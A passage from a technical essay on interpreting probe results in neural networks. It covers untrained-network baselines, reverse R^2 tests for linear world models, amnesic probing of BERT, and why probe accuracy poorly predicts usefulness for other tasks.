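$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; a]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

If the joined vector scores 96% in this example, the layer adds 4 points to what a linear classifier can get from the pixels. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtracting the word-embedding baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from losing information that the word embeddings already provided. The same test could also be applied to the Forward-Forward ResNets of Wu and colleagues, which scored below a typical pixel classifier on MNIST.

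Untrained networks can be a strong baseline. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain this with the theory of random features in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A wide layer with random weights computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target. In their simulation, two hidden numbers passed through 256 random cosine functions and then a small ReLU network. When the ReLU network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly without any training of the network.

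When the property is simple and the layer is wide, training may have little room to improve the score. Real pictures are harder, so the baseline won't always be this good. Training also doesn't always make information easier to recover. Spiridonov and colleagues found that the difference between trained and random weights varied across nine image networks, although they were recovering a layer's input rather than a class.

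### Linear decoding and linear representation

Even perfect probe accuracy doesn't show that the class is a main feature of the representation. Suppose one unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on the class, and 99 other units have the same variance but don't depend on the class. A linear probe can reach 100% accuracy using the first unit, although the class accounts for only 1% of the variance of the activations.

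Kutluozen and colleagues define a much stronger property, a *linear world model*. Let $z$ be the factors that produced the picture, such as an object's position, after standardisation. The activation then has the form

$$f(x) = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon,$$

where the residual $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $z$ and has little variance compared with $Wz$. To test for this, they turn the probe round and predict the activations from the factors. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the factors explains. In the example with 100 units it is 0.01.

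In the simulation with 1,024 units, a network trained with a penalty on large weights had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99, while one trained without the penalty had 0.78. The ordinary probe gave both a score of 1.000. For wide untrained networks, the ordinary score was also close to 1, but the reverse score was only about 0.2. The researchers then tested six pretrained vision transformers on artificial scenes and concluded that pretraining produces structure beyond that of random features, but that this structure falls well short of a linear world model.

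They also propose checking whether the leading directions of variation follow the factors and whether a probe still works when the style of the pictures changes. Low scores on these tests rule out a linear world model, but the tests can't prove that a network has one. A low reverse score isn't necessarily a fault, because a network that represents shape, colour, position and lighting can't devote most of its variance to each of them. The result limits what we can say about a representation's geometry, but a held-out masked score is still good evidence that a linear classifier can read the class.

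### Whether the network uses the information

A network can contain information that it never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations.

To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to remove the property and see how the network's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase linguistic properties one at a time from BERT's final activations, then passed the altered activations to its word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

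| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
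| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for dependencies is harder to interpret, because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

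Elazar and colleagues report practically no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property ($p = 0.87$). This is limited evidence, because there were only six properties and their baselines differ widely. Always choosing the most common value is right 86% of the time for named entities but only 11% for dependencies. Subtracting this baseline from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction when a property is removed to 0.77. That loss also tends to grow with the number of directions removed, so the higher figure isn't conclusive either. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing because it shows directly that a readable property can be unimportant.

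The results also depend on whether BERT can see the word. In another experiment, BERT had to guess hidden words. Removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so BERT seems to use this property slightly in that setting. In experiments that removed parts of GPT-2, another language model, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that probe accuracy didn't reflect a property's importance. Belinkov cites some contrary evidence from a study by Lovering and colleagues, in which properties with shorter description lengths had more influence on a network's predictions.

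Elazar and colleagues say that a network can't use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. That is reasonable when the next step is linear, but the matching layer above is a counterexample for masked probes, because its masked score is 50% even though its classification depends entirely on the class of the picture.

For a Forward-Forward network, the experiment therefore has to include labels. A researcher could find the class directions from masked activations, remove them from one layer in every labelled pass, and measure how much accuracy falls when the network tries every label. If accuracy fell more than it does when random directions are removed, that would suggest that the later layers use the class directions. It wouldn't prove that they use the picture's class, because the same directions may also carry the written label.

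### Better for which task?

Accuracy on one class label is weak evidence of a representation's usefulness for another task. Suppose each picture shows a red or blue square or circle, and the class is the shape. Each network has a layer of two units with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average activations are as follows.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
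| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network A uses both units for shape, so its two classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and a linear probe scores $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%. In network B the shapes are only 1 apart, so the probe scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. But if the new task is to name the colour, B scores 84.1% and A scores 50%, no better than chance, because A has discarded everything that didn't help it classify shape.

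Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan found a milder version of this in real networks in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024). They compared stochastic gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. Each training set had two features related to the class. They fitted a linear probe for each feature on balanced data, where the two features were unrelated, so that the probe couldn't use one to guess the other.

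On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, the networks' test errors were 4.7% with ordinary training and 4.3% with SAM. Probes for gender, the harder of the two features, had errors of 20.9% and 15.1%, respectively. On pictures that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph, both methods had test errors of at most 0.1%, but the probe errors for the photograph were 12.7% with ordinary training and 10.2% with SAM. SAM did at least as well as ordinary training on every measure, but it would have been hard to predict from the networks' test errors how much the probe errors would differ.

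The same problem affects comparisons of learning rules, such as the transfer tests in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*. A researcher who wants to call one representation better should therefore choose the tasks in advance, score both networks on all of them, and limit the claim to tasks of that kind.
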